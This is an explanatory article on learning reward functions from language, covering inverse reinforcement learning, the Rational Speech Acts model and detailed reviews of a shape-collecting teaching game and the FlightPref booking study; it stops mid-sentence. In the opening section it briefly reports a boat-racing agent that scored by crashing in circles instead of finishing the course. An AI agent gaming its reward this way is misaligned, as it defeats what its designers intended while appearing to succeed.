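# Learning Reward Functions from Natural Language

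## What it means to learn a reward from language

In reward learning from natural language, a machine learning agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) infers what a person wants from what that person says. It learns a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and tries to maximize the total. Programmers usually write this rule by hand, and often it does not quite match what they meant. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

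*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a traveller who tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." An instruction follower finds the JetBlue flight on the list and books it. A reward learner books the same flight and also estimates what the traveller will want next time. The traveller may be loyal to JetBlue, or JetBlue may just have had the best departure that day. The difference between the two systems appears a week later, when there is a new list of flights and nobody has given an instruction.

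### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the field's standard vocabulary. At each decision, the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation (for example, a cleaning robot's location and remaining charge), and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. If the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, the arrangement is a Markov decision process. A designer can always meet this condition by including the history in the state, though the state may then become very large.

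Booking a flight is simpler. The agent picks one flight from a list, and the pick has no effect on the next list. This is a one-step Markov decision process, usually called a contextual bandit. The list is the context and each flight is an "arm", as on a slot machine. Contextual bandits suit research on language because they separate learning a reward from planning many steps ahead to get it, as Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to talk so AI will learn*. The paper uses "horizon" to mean the number of decisions an agent will make based on one utterance. The instruction follower above has a horizon of one.

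The simplest reward function just adds up features. A feature φ is a measurable property of an outcome, a weight w is the value a person puts on it, and the reward is

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

A flight can be described by two features, whether it is with JetBlue and whether it is expensive, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Ana values JetBlue at 2 and expense at −1, her weights are (2, −1). Ben does not care about the airline and likes expensive flights, perhaps because the seats are better, so his weights are (0, 1).

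| Flight | JetBlue | Expensive | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: JetBlue, expensive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: Delta, cheap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: JetBlue, cheap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D: Delta, expensive | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the choices and looks for the weights. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. People are not optimal, however, so later work mostly assumes that they are noisily rational: they usually take the better option, and they slip more often when the options are close. The standard formula for this is the Boltzmann rule, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to nearly every kind of human feedback:

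P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(b))

The sum runs over every option b available to the person. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best option. With β = 1, Ana picks flight A over flight B with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 per cent. Economists derived the same formula by assuming that people always take the option they value most, but that each option's value includes a random part the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two accounts predict the same behaviour when their scales match.

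Ben also picks flight A over flight B 73 per cent of the time. An observer could not tell him and Ana apart from this choice, however often they made it, yet Ana would take C over D and Ben would take D over C. This is an example of the identifiability problem, which is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note a trivial case in which a reward function gives every action the same number, making all behaviour optimal, including whatever the person did.

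More varied choices would separate Ana from Ben. Other ambiguities survive any amount of data from one environment. Take a reward r(s, a) for action a in state s, choose any function Φ of the state, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the expected value and γ is the discount, the factor by which later rewards count for less. The agent receives Φ for the state it is in and pays back the discounted Φ of the state it is about to enter. Over a long trajectory these payments cancel, except for a starting amount that no action can change. Kang shows that a noisily rational person behaves identically under r and r′. The converse also holds: in a given environment, two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities can differ only in this way, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch establish in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

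How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner often doesn't need the one true reward, because every candidate may lead to the same policy. This is less reliable when the agent moves to a new environment, because the extra term in r′ contains the old environment's transition probabilities and may no longer cancel.

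Armstrong and Mindermann raise a worse problem by dropping the assumption that people are roughly rational. Someone who always takes the best option under a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst option under −R. Watching them in more environments does not help, and they argue that preferring simple explanations does not help either, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. So a learner has to start with some assumption about people that it cannot get from observation. The same is true of speech, which is also behaviour. A listener who takes "I like JetBlue" as evidence of liking JetBlue has already assumed that the speaker is not perverse.

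### What a sentence can add

Many systems learn from pairwise preferences instead of demonstrations. A person looks at two outcomes and says which is better. This is easy to do, but each answer carries little information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, write the information gained from a question as a difference:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

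H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer before asking, which is at most one bit when there are two possible answers. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because the person does not always answer consistently. It can only reduce the gain, so a question yields at most one bit, and it reaches that limit only when both answers seem equally likely beforehand and the person never errs. If a traveller's reward has eight weights, each with five possible values, there are 390,625 combinations. Identifying one takes at least 19 error-free answers, whichever questions the learner asks.

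A sentence has no such limit. If the same traveller states one of the eight weights outright, and its five possible values were equally likely beforehand, that remark conveys log₂5, or about 2.3 bits. The choice of topic carries information too. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to "move farther from the stove". The remark implies that a path farther from the stove would be better than the one the robot took, and suggests that this change matters more than the others the person could have asked for.

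Language can also convey preferences about things that are not present. A traveller can rule out overnight flights even when none are listed. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a guide who warns a beginner about a poisonous mushroom that neither has come across on their walk, which the guide could not do just by picking mushrooms. This seems to me the best argument for using language to teach about rare and dangerous cases, since a demonstration would have to wait until the danger was present.

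Language, however, works only when speaker and listener already share a good deal of context. When *Show or Tell?* (2020) removed visual information that teachers and learners had otherwise shared, demonstrations held up better than explanations, though they were less specific. Explanations were more precise when they succeeded, but often incomplete at first. Many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects ("pink circles") but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

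### Updating beliefs about the weights

One sentence rarely settles what somebody wants, so a careful learner keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) · P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the learner's belief before hearing the utterance u. P(u | w) is the likelihood, the chance that a person with weights w would say u. ∝ means "proportional to", and the learner rescales the results so that they add up to one.

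Suppose the learner knows that its user has either Ana's weights or Ben's, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The user picks flight A over flight B. A user with either set of weights would do so 73 per cent of the time, so the belief stays at 50–50. But the user also said "the JetBlue flight". Suppose people like Ana would use those words 80 per cent of the time and "the expensive flight" otherwise, and people like Ben would do the reverse. The learner's belief in Ana's weights then rises to 80 per cent. A second remark of the same kind, about another list, raises it to 94 per cent. This second increase assumes that, given the user's weights, the two remarks are independent, which they may not be if the user has just got into the habit of naming airlines.

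### The Rational Speech Acts model

A common source for the 80 per cent is the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model from cognitive science. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners infer more than words literally mean because they expect speakers to be truthful, informative and brief. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model as three layers of reasoning, each built on the one below.

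Sumers and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who says, "I ate some of the cookies." Her listener, Bob, understands that she did not eat them all, although "some" would still be true if she had. To quantify this, suppose Alice can say "none", "some" or "all", and there are three possible situations: she ate no cookies, some but not all, or all of them. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) uses the same set-up. Now w stands for the actual situation, which Bob does not know.

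The literal listener, L₀, takes an utterance at its conventional meaning and infers nothing from the choice of words:

L₀(w | u) ∝ Lex(u, w)

Lex(u, w) is 1 if utterance u is true in situation w and 0 if it is false. "All" is true in only one situation, but "some" is true in two, "some but not all" and "all", so a literal listener who hears "some" gives each a probability of 50 per cent.

The speaker, S₁, picks the utterance that will best lead such a listener to the truth:

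S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with utterances in place of flights. If Alice ate everything, the literal listener infers this with probability 1 from "all" and ½ from "some". With β = 1, she therefore says "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three. If she left a few, "some" is her only true option. Scontras and colleagues also subtract a penalty for long or awkward utterances, which is zero here.

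The pragmatic listener, L₁, works back from the utterance to the situation that would have produced it:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

Bob hears "some". At β = 1, Alice would certainly have said it if she had left a few cookies, and would have said it one time in three if she had left none. With equal priors, Bob therefore gives "not all" a probability of 75 per cent. With a more careful speaker, at β = 4, the figure is 94 per cent. The result also depends on the prior. If Bob was initially 80 per cent sure that Alice had finished the plate, with the other 20 per cent on "some but not all", then at β = 1 hearing "some" lowers that 80 per cent only to 57 per cent.

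A pragmatic listener learns a reward by inferring the user's reward weights from what the user said and what they could have said instead. Jeon and colleagues show why this helps with an ordinary command. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but it can take into account that a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

The model depends on a correct assumption about what speakers are trying to do. On a list that holds only flights A and B, "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify the same flight equally well. A speaker who only wants that flight booked has no reason to prefer either phrase, so the listener learns nothing from the wording. The wording is evidence about Ana and Ben only if speakers also mean to reveal what they like. Lin and colleagues build this assumption into their flight-booking model, and if it is wrong,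 the inference is wrong too. Sumers and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose conclusions are only as accurate as his understanding of Alice.

### From words to things

All of this assumes that the listener knows what the words refer to. Grounding is the problem of linking words to things in the agent's environment. A reward function scores trajectories, not sentences, so "Avoid the rug" has no reward until it is connected to the paths that stay off the rug. Jeon and colleagues make this connection with a grounding function, which maps each sentence to the set of trajectories that fit it and treats them all as equally likely. Such a function is easy to write for one rug but much harder to learn for whatever people may say about a real kitchen. Most RSA models assume that speaker and listener already agree on the grounding.

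Methods for learning rewards from language therefore differ in what they learn, which may be a few weights on named features, a reward model (a trained network that predicts reward), or program code. They also differ in how they interpret language, using a fixed vocabulary, a model of the speaker, or a large language model. Their tests measure different things too. Some experimenters assign people a secret set of weights and check how closely the learner recovers it. Others report held-out accuracy, which is how often the inferred reward picks the truly best option in situations the learner has not seen. Others check only whether the robot did the job or the user was satisfied. Success on one test does not guarantee success on another. For example, a learner that mistook Ana for Ben would still have booked her the right flight the first time.

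## Free-form feedback from a teacher: Sumers et al. (2021)

Someone who wants a cleaning robot to charge in the living room may say "Great job" when they find it there. If the robot is in the kitchen instead, the same person may point out that it should have gone to the living room, or complain, "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." Most earlier systems could use only one kind of feedback, such as commands or simple rewards and punishments. In *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) let teachers type anything they liked and built three artificial learners that inferred reward weights from the messages.

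Two of the learners treat a remark as having a tone, from very negative to very positive, and a target, which is whatever the remark is about. If the tone is positive, the target's features are probably worth having. The other learner is a neural network without this structure built in, and it learns from examples how words relate to reward weights.

### The shape-collecting game

To collect examples of natural teaching, Sumers and colleagues made an online game for two players, a learner and a teacher. The learner steers a robot with the arrow keys to collect coloured objects, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Both players see the objects' colours and shapes, but only the teacher sees their values. The learner has eight seconds to collect objects, and then the teacher can send chat messages for as long as they like before the next level begins with new objects. The researchers recruited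 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and had them play ten levels in 104 pairs. Everyone got $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.00 based on the learner's score, so teachers had a reason to teach well.

An object's colour (pink, blue or yellow) determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape (circle, square or triangle) determined by how much. For one teacher, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Shuffling the colours and shapes gave 36 reward functions, so a learner could not do well just by assuming that every teacher preferred pink.

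The reward for a round can be written as a weighted sum, as in the flight example, if each of the nine combinations of colour and shape (pink square, pink circle and so on) is a separate feature. Each feature is now a count of objects instead of a one or a zero. Separate weights for colour and shape would not work, because a square adds a lot to the reward in a good colour and subtracts a lot in a bad one.

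Each level had 20 objects, five in each corner, and players had only enough time in eight seconds to reach one corner. A player can take 31 non-empty combinations of five objects, so the four corners offer 124 options. This makes each level a contextual bandit, like booking a flight.

### Finding the tone and the target

The method first splits each message at punctuation and treats the pieces separately. For example, "Pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" becomes two remarks, one about pink objects and one about squares.

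It then scores the tone of each piece with VADER, a program designed for social media posts. VADER has a list of words with a positive or negative value for each. As vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* explains, it adds up the values of the words in a sentence, adjusts them by a set of rules, and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1. The rules cover things like negation, intensifying words and capital letters. The source code in NLTK, a widely used language-processing library, gives the scaling as

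score = s / √(s² + 15)

where s is the adjusted total. Sumers and colleagues multiply the result by 30 and call it the sentiment, ζ. A total of −2.5, for example, becomes −0.54 and then −16, which is the sentiment they list for "I think Yellow is bad". Doubling the total to −5 takes the sentiment only to −24. However strong the words, it never passes 30 in either direction.

Finding the target of the feedback is harder, because teachers refer to different things. "Good job" is about what the learner just did, "top left would have been better" is about something it could have done, and "yellow is bad" is about a feature wherever it occurs. Sumers and colleagues took these three forms of feedback from research on how human teachers talk to students.

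| Form | Example | Sentiment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | The objects the learner collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The objects in the top left corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | Every feature that includes yellow |

Imperative feedback is an instruction given after the action it concerns, and descriptive feedback is what the later literature calls a description. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, keeps the same division. It sorts the intent behind feedback into evaluating, instructing and describing, and adds a category for behaviour with none of these intents.

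A small classifier decides which form each piece takes. The researchers labelled 685 remarks from pilot games by hand and trained a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in them. It reached an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean no mistakes. The method then writes the target as a list f of nine numbers, one for each feature:

- For evaluative feedback, f counts the objects of each kind that the learner collected.
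- For imperative feedback, f counts the objects of each kind in the corner that the teacher mentioned.
- For descriptive feedback, f has a 1 for each feature the teacher named and a 0 for the rest.

Finally, the method rescales f so that its nine numbers add up to 1. Otherwise, praise for a round with five objects would weigh more than a remark about one feature. After rescaling, the method treats praise as a claim about the average value of the objects, not their total.

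The method discards some of the information in imperative feedback. "Top left would have been better" implies that the corner the learner chose was worse, but the method uses only the praise for the top left. It also credits everything in that corner, including any bad objects that the teacher would have told the learner to leave alone.

According to the classifier, evaluative feedback appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive in 34 per cent and imperative in only 6 per cent (a teacher could use more than one form). Imperatives were probably rare because listing the best set of objects takes more effort than saying which kinds are good. Teachers mostly began with descriptions and moved to simple praise as their learners improved. They returned to descriptions on level 6, where learners scored poorly. A system that accepts only praise and blame would therefore miss the descriptions that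 teachers mostly give at the start, when the learner knows least.

### From sentiment to weights

The learner now has a number for the tone and a list for the target, and needs to turn them into reward weights. It assumes that the sentiment equals the average value of whatever the teacher was talking about, plus some noise:

ζ = f · w + noise, with a noise variance of 0.5

This is linear regression, with sentiment as the outcome and the target features as the inputs. The learner looks for weights that explain how pleased or displeased the teacher sounded, whereas inverse reinforcement learning explains a person's choices.

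The learner does the regression in Bayesian form, so that it keeps track of its uncertainty. Before the first message, it believes that each weight is around 0 with a variance of 25. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 5, so the learner is about 95 per cent sure that each weight lies between −10 and 10, the range that players saw in a practice level. It stores its best guesses in a list μ and its uncertainty in a table Σ, which has the variance of each weight on the diagonal and the covariances between weights elsewhere. After each remark it updates both:

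k = Σf / (fᵀΣf + 0.5)

new μ = μ + k · (ζ − f · μ)

new Σ = Σ − k fᵀΣ

The term in brackets in the second line is the surprise, the difference between the sentiment the learner heard and the sentiment it expected. The list k sets how far each weight moves in response. Weights move more if the remark was about them and if the learner was still unsure of them.

Suppose the first message is "The light-blue squares are high valued", with a sentiment of +13. It refers to one feature, so f is 1 for blue squares and 0 for the other eight features. Then fᵀΣf is 25, and k for blue squares is 25/25.5, or 0.98. The learner's best guess for the blue-square weight rises from 0 to 12.75, and the variance falls from 25 to 0.49, so the learner is now sure of its value to within a point or two. The other eight weights do not change.

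"I think Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of −16 and names three features, since there are yellow circles, squares and triangles. Each gets ⅓ in f, so fᵀΣf is 25/3, or 8.33, and k for each yellow feature is 8.33/8.83, or 0.94. All three best guesses fall to −15.1, but each variance only falls from 25 to about 17.1, so the learner is still quite unsure about any one yellow feature. It is much surer of their average, which has a variance of 0.47. Each pair of these features now has a covariance of −7.9, so if yellow circles turn out to be better than −15.1, yellow squares and triangles must be worse.

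So the learner knows the sum of the three weights but not the individual weights. This hardly matters for a bad colour such as yellow, because all three guesses are well below zero and the learner will avoid yellow objects. With a good colour, though, the learner can miss out on many points. After "pink is good", a corner with three pink triangles looks just as attractive as a corner with three pink squares, though the triangles may bring 6 points and the squares 27. A teacher would have to add something like "go for the squares next time".

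Praise creates the same difficulty, and earlier messages help to resolve it. Suppose the learner collects two pink squares and, by mistake, one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent" (+17). If this were the first message of the game, the learner would divide the credit in proportion to the number of each object, valuing pink squares at 19.7 and yellow circles at 9.8. But a learner that has already been told yellow is bad would have predicted a sentiment of −5.0 for this round, and it attributes most of the difference to the pink squares. Their value rises to 27.2, while yellow circles only recover to −5.8. Its estimate for yellow squares and triangles even drops, from −15.1 to −19.4, although the round contained neither.

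Some of these figures are well above 10, the most any object could be worth. Overestimates are harmless if every weight is multiplied by the same positive number, because the best option stays the same. But a person's tone does not always rise with value. If a teacher enthusiastically calls two fairly good objects "excellent" and describes a very good one calmly, the two fairly good objects can rank above the very good one.

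After n remarks about one feature alone, the learner's best guess about that feature is the sum of their sentiments divided by n + 0.02. This is nearly the average of those sentiments, with old and new remarks counting equally. The noise variance of 0.5 implies that each sentiment is accurate to within a point or two on a scale from −30 to 30, which is optimistic for a score computed by adding up word values.

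The learner chooses its next move by drawing one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and taking the best of the 124 options under those weights. The drawn weights are close to its best guess where it is sure, but vary from round to round where it is unsure, which leads it to try objects that nobody has mentioned.

The regression also assumes that praise evaluates the objects the learner collected. Sumers and colleagues note in passing that a teacher might instead be reacting to what the learner seems to want. If a learner went straight for the pink squares but could reach only one, "good job" would then mean "you have understood", not "one pink square is a good result". To interpret praise this way, the learner would need a model of choice like the Boltzmann rule instead of a simple average over the objects.

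### What teachers leave out

The learner described so far, which Sumers and colleagues call "literal", takes sentiment and target at face value, so it misreads some common remarks. Many teachers wrote only "top left" or "pink circles", and plainly meant it as a recommendation. VADER finds no positive or negative word in such remarks and gives them a neutral score. Under the regression formula, a sentiment of 0 counts as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing. If the learner already valued them at 12.7 after one good report, hearing just "pink circles" would cut that to 6.4.

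The "pragmatic" learner adds two rules to the literal one. The first sets the sentiment to +15 whenever the detected tone is neutral. In the same example, pink circles would go up to 13.9 instead of down. The rule is based on Grice's maxim of quantity, which implies that speakers leave out what the listener can infer. A teacher who mentions pink circles therefore doesn't need to add that they are good.

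The second rule concerns features that the teacher does not mention. After every ordinary update, the pragmatic learner makes another with a sentiment of −30 for all of these features, which lowers their weights slightly. This follows Grice's maxim of relation, that people say what is relevant. If blue triangles were valuable, the teacher would probably have mentioned them. The teachers in *Show or Tell?* behaved this way, often leaving out the worthless objects.

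This rule is more useful than it looks because the learners act on random draws. The literal learner keeps an unmentioned feature at 0, so about half of its draws are positive, and in those rounds it will pick up an object that may lose it 10 points. The pragmatic learner mostly leaves such objects alone, but it can also forget earlier lessons. If a teacher recommends pink squares in one round and pink circles in the next, the learner lowers the value of squares even though the teacher has not changed their mind about them.

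Neither rule involves the kind of reasoning about the speaker that the Rational Speech Acts model describes. The researchers chose fixed rules for simplicity. A year later, in *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues replaced them with a full speaker model.

### A network trained on the conversations

The literal and pragmatic learners depend on word lists hand-written for this game. The neural network was meant to avoid them. Its inputs are the teacher's message and the number of objects of each kind that the learner collected, and it outputs nine numbers, its estimate of the reward weights. Sumers and colleagues compare this approach to training a household robot on many people's remarks at the factory, then having it adapt to its owner.

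The network is small. It represents each word as a list of 30 numbers, averages these lists across the message, adds the object counts, and passes the result through one hidden layer of 128 units. Over several rounds, the learner treats each of the network's outputs as a new observation of the weights and combines it with its earlier beliefs, much as in the regression.

The researchers had few conversations to train on, and most rounds had gone well. A network trained on all of them could have learned to predict as if every round were successful, whatever the teacher said. They therefore discarded successful rounds until half of the remaining rounds were unsuccessful, leaving 388 rounds from 98 teachers. They then created more examples by swapping colours and shapes. If a teacher wrote "get the pink squares" under one reward function, they could replace "pink" with "blue" in the message,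 the object counts and the true weights to get an equally valid example. They did this for all 36 reward functions. They tested the network only on teachers and reward functions it had not trained on.

The network learned something like two of the three forms of feedback, although none of them were built into it. When a message named a colour or shape, the network changed the weights of those features, regardless of what the learner had collected. When a message contained only praise or criticism, the network changed the weights of the objects in the last round. The other two learners get this same division between descriptive and evaluative feedback from a classifier.

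### Results with live teachers

For the main test, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new people from Prolific, another site for paid online studies, and had each teach one of the three artificial learners. They also replayed the conversations from the first experiment to the same learners. In a replay, the teacher cannot react to what the artificial learner does. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score on each level, averaged over the ten levels.

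| Learner | Replayed conversations | Live teachers | Number of live teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human learners | – | 44.3 | 104 |

Each average includes the first level, which a learner plays before its teacher sends any feedback, so even an ideal learner would average less than 100. All three artificial learners improved over the levels. The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human learners from the first experiment, and the other two were about 10 points behind the humans.

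The firmest result is that the pragmatic learner outperformed the literal one. In the published analysis, which combines the live and replayed games, it scored 7.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The two learners differ only in the pragmatic learner's rules for neutral remarks and unmentioned features, so the whole gain comes from those two rules. This means teachers were conveying a good deal of information that the literal learner ignored. In the same analysis, the network scored 11.5 points below the pragmatic learner (interval 3.7 to 19.4). The difference between the network and the literal learner was too small and uncertain to mean much.

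It is less clear how much live teaching helps. In the preprint, Sumers and colleagues reported a significant benefit from live interaction. The published analysis, which accounts for the ten scores from each pair not being independent, finds no significant effect of live teaching itself (p = 0.94). It does find that the benefit grows over the rounds (p = 0.02), perhaps because teachers adjust their messages to what the learner does. The network showed the largest difference, scoring 25.3 on replays and 35.0 live. On replays it did very badly with a few teachers who phrased things unusually, whereas a live teacher can rephrase a message that has no effect.

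In a separate test of each form of feedback, the learners received messages drawn at random from all the teachers in the first experiment, along with the rounds the messages referred to. They played 100 new levels after each message.

| Learner | All messages | Evaluative | Descriptive | Imperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
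| Network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |

The two pragmatic rules raised the score on every form of feedback, with the largest gain, 17.6 points, on descriptions. This fits the way the rules work, because a description names only a few features, which leaves more to infer from those it omits. Imperatives were the least useful form for both learners that could use them, perhaps because the method credits every object in the corner. The network has no score for imperatives because its inputs include the objects that the learner collected but not the layout of the level, so it cannot connect "top left" to colours or shapes.

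All three learners did better with messages from many teachers than with messages from one, because one teacher's odd phrasing does less damage when the next message comes from somebody else. The network gained the most, so it did better than the literal learner on the mixed messages, even though it did worse on replays and about as well with live teachers. Running only the mixed test would have made the network look clearly superior, but a robot at home has one owner or a few, which is much closer to the live test.

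### What the scores depend on

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human learners is rough. The human learners saw their own score after every level and could learn something about the rewards from it, while the artificial learners saw only messages, which put them at a disadvantage. Other differences favoured the artificial learners. A human learner had to steer the robot to the right objects within eight seconds, while an artificial learner only had to pick an option. Some human learners also ignored their teachers, who wrote frustrated messages, and the researchers kept those games in the data. The two groups of teachers were recruited from different websites. "Near-human" here therefore means close to the average paid volunteer in a short online game rather than to an attentive student.

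Three numbers in the method were tuned to the game with a grid search, which tries many settings and keeps the ones that score best: the factor of 30 for sentiment, the noise variance of 0.5 and the −30 for unmentioned features. If the search used the conversations from the first experiment, the replay scores will overstate how well the literal and pragmatic learners do. The live test is better evidence because its teachers were new. But it used the same game, and a good penalty for unmentioned features probably depends on how many features there are and how many of them are good. With nine features, a teacher can mention all the important ones in a few messages. In a kitchen with hundreds, most of what a person cares about will go unmentioned for weeks, and a learner that penalizes it after every remark will be wrong about most of it.

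The network's main failure was with negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad". This matters because warnings are among the most useful things a teacher can offer. The preprint attributes the failure to the averaging of words, which discards their order, so "pink is good and yellow is bad" and "yellow is good and pink is bad" look identical to the network. The published version says that such remarks were rare and that more data would help. Both explanations are probably right. More data would teach the network what "bad" does to a single colour, but the network still couldn't tell those two sentences apart as long as it averages their words.

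Another weakness is the use of one sentiment score for a whole round. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), who use sentiment scoring as a baseline in *From Words To Rewards*, object that a single score may miss the sense of a remark like "the start is good, but the end is bad". The literal learner would split this remark at the comma and score the tone of each half correctly. But if the classifier marked both halves as evaluative, the learner would apply each of them to the whole round, and the praise and the criticism would roughly cancel. This does little harm in the shape game, because the objects are worth the same in any order. It would do far more harm on a long route where one wrong turn spoiled an otherwise good trajectory.

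Grounding is the hardest part to carry over to other settings. To find the target of a description, the program searches for colour and shape words from a list, which counts "magenta", "purple" and "violet" as pink. To find the target of an imperative, it searches for the name of a corner. This was enough because the researchers had picked colours and shapes that are easy to name, and every imperative in the game referred to a group of objects in one place. Such lists would not be enough for the paper's own example of a household robot. From "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", the robot should learn to avoid the kitchen when its owner is there, but it may still use it when the owner is out. The word "seeing" expresses this condition, and a list of rooms and objects would not include it.

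## Flight requests that reveal preferences: Lin et al. (2022)

Lin and colleagues asked how much a system can learn about someone's reward function from their requests to book a flight. Unlike the teachers in the shape game, who spoke after the learner had acted and meant to teach it, people booking a flight speak first and mostly just want the flight. A request points to one of the options, and the system can infer what sort of person would want that option. The wording is further evidence because it hints at why the speaker wants it.

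A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is the most expensive option may have put up with the high fare to fly JetBlue, and may well choose the cheaper of two JetBlue flights next time. Earlier systems that learned rewards from commands paired with trajectories used only the action each command referred to, so they would miss this.

### The FlightPref game

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues built FlightPref, an online game for two players, a customer and an assistant. Only the customer sees a set of weights for eight features of a flight. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, list the features: price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, how long before the customer's meeting the flight arrives, and one feature each for American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest. The game draws each weight at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5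 and 1, which allows 390,625 different customers, including some with odd preferences, such as for high fares and long stopovers.

A game has six rounds, each with three new flights, but the weights stay the same throughout. In the first round, the customer describes the flight they want. From then on, the assistant can either guess the best flight or ask for another description. A correct choice earns 25 points, a wrong one loses 100, and asking loses 20. With this scoring, guessing is better than asking only when the assistant is more than 64 per cent sure. Customers therefore have a reason to say things that will still be useful in later rounds. The instructions also encouraged this by telling players to imagine an assistant who gradually learns what the customer likes.

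The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a 15-minute trial of the game. Each pair played six games for $4 per person, plus 20 cents for every 25 points. Players sent 2,568 messages in 813 games, about three per game. Some customers only identified a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others tried to describe all their preferences at once, but still left it unclear how they would trade one feature against another. Many messages did a bit of both. For example, "One stop that is short" identifies a flight and also reveals something about the customer's taste in stops.

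### Two reasons for saying something

Lin and colleagues model the customer as a speaker with two aims, getting the right flight from the current list and telling the assistant what they like. The probability that a customer with weights w sends the message u is a mixture:

S(u | w, list) = α · p_action(u | w, list) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | w)

Here p_action is the chance that the speaker sends u to point out a flight, and p_reward is the chance that the speaker sends it to describe their preferences. The list affects only p_action. Lin and colleagues call α, which lies between 0 and 1, the speaker's nearsightedness. At α = 1 the speaker cares only about the current list, which amounts to a horizon of one. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker intended overgeneralized and did worse than a literal listener.

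To compute p_action, the model needs to know which flight the customer has in mind and how they would point to it:

p_action(u | w, list) = Σ p_refer(u | f, list) · p_opt(f | w, list)

The sum runs over the three flights f. The factor p_opt is the Boltzmann rule, with β set to infinity because customers mostly described their best option. So only the best flight under w contributes to the sum.

The other factor, p_refer, comes from a base listener, a neural network that takes a message and a list of flights and assigns each flight a probability. The model scores each of a fixed set of messages a customer might have sent by the probability the base listener assigns to flight f given that message, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. It therefore assumes that customers who want flight f are most likely to send the messages most likely to make the base listener pick it.

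All weights that favour the same flight get the same p_action, so in any one round this term sorts the 390,625 possible customers into at most three groups. This is another case of the identifiability problem, and it is the main reason for adding p_reward, which can distinguish between two customers who want the same flight.

A second network, the base speaker, supplies p_reward. It takes a set of weights and gives a probability to each message in the fixed set, without using the list of flights. Both networks use BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to turn a message into a list of numbers. A smaller network turns the flight or the weights into another list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a higher total means a better match.

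The base speaker was harder to train because messages like "i like the flight that is $64" can't be predicted from a set of weights. Lin and colleagues therefore trained it alongside a companion network that predicts messages from the best flight. Messages counted more in the base speaker's training if the weights explained them well, and less if the flight did. They also altered some messages, for example by replacing "jetblue" with "delta", and trained the base speaker to tell the originals from the altered versions.

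The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule:

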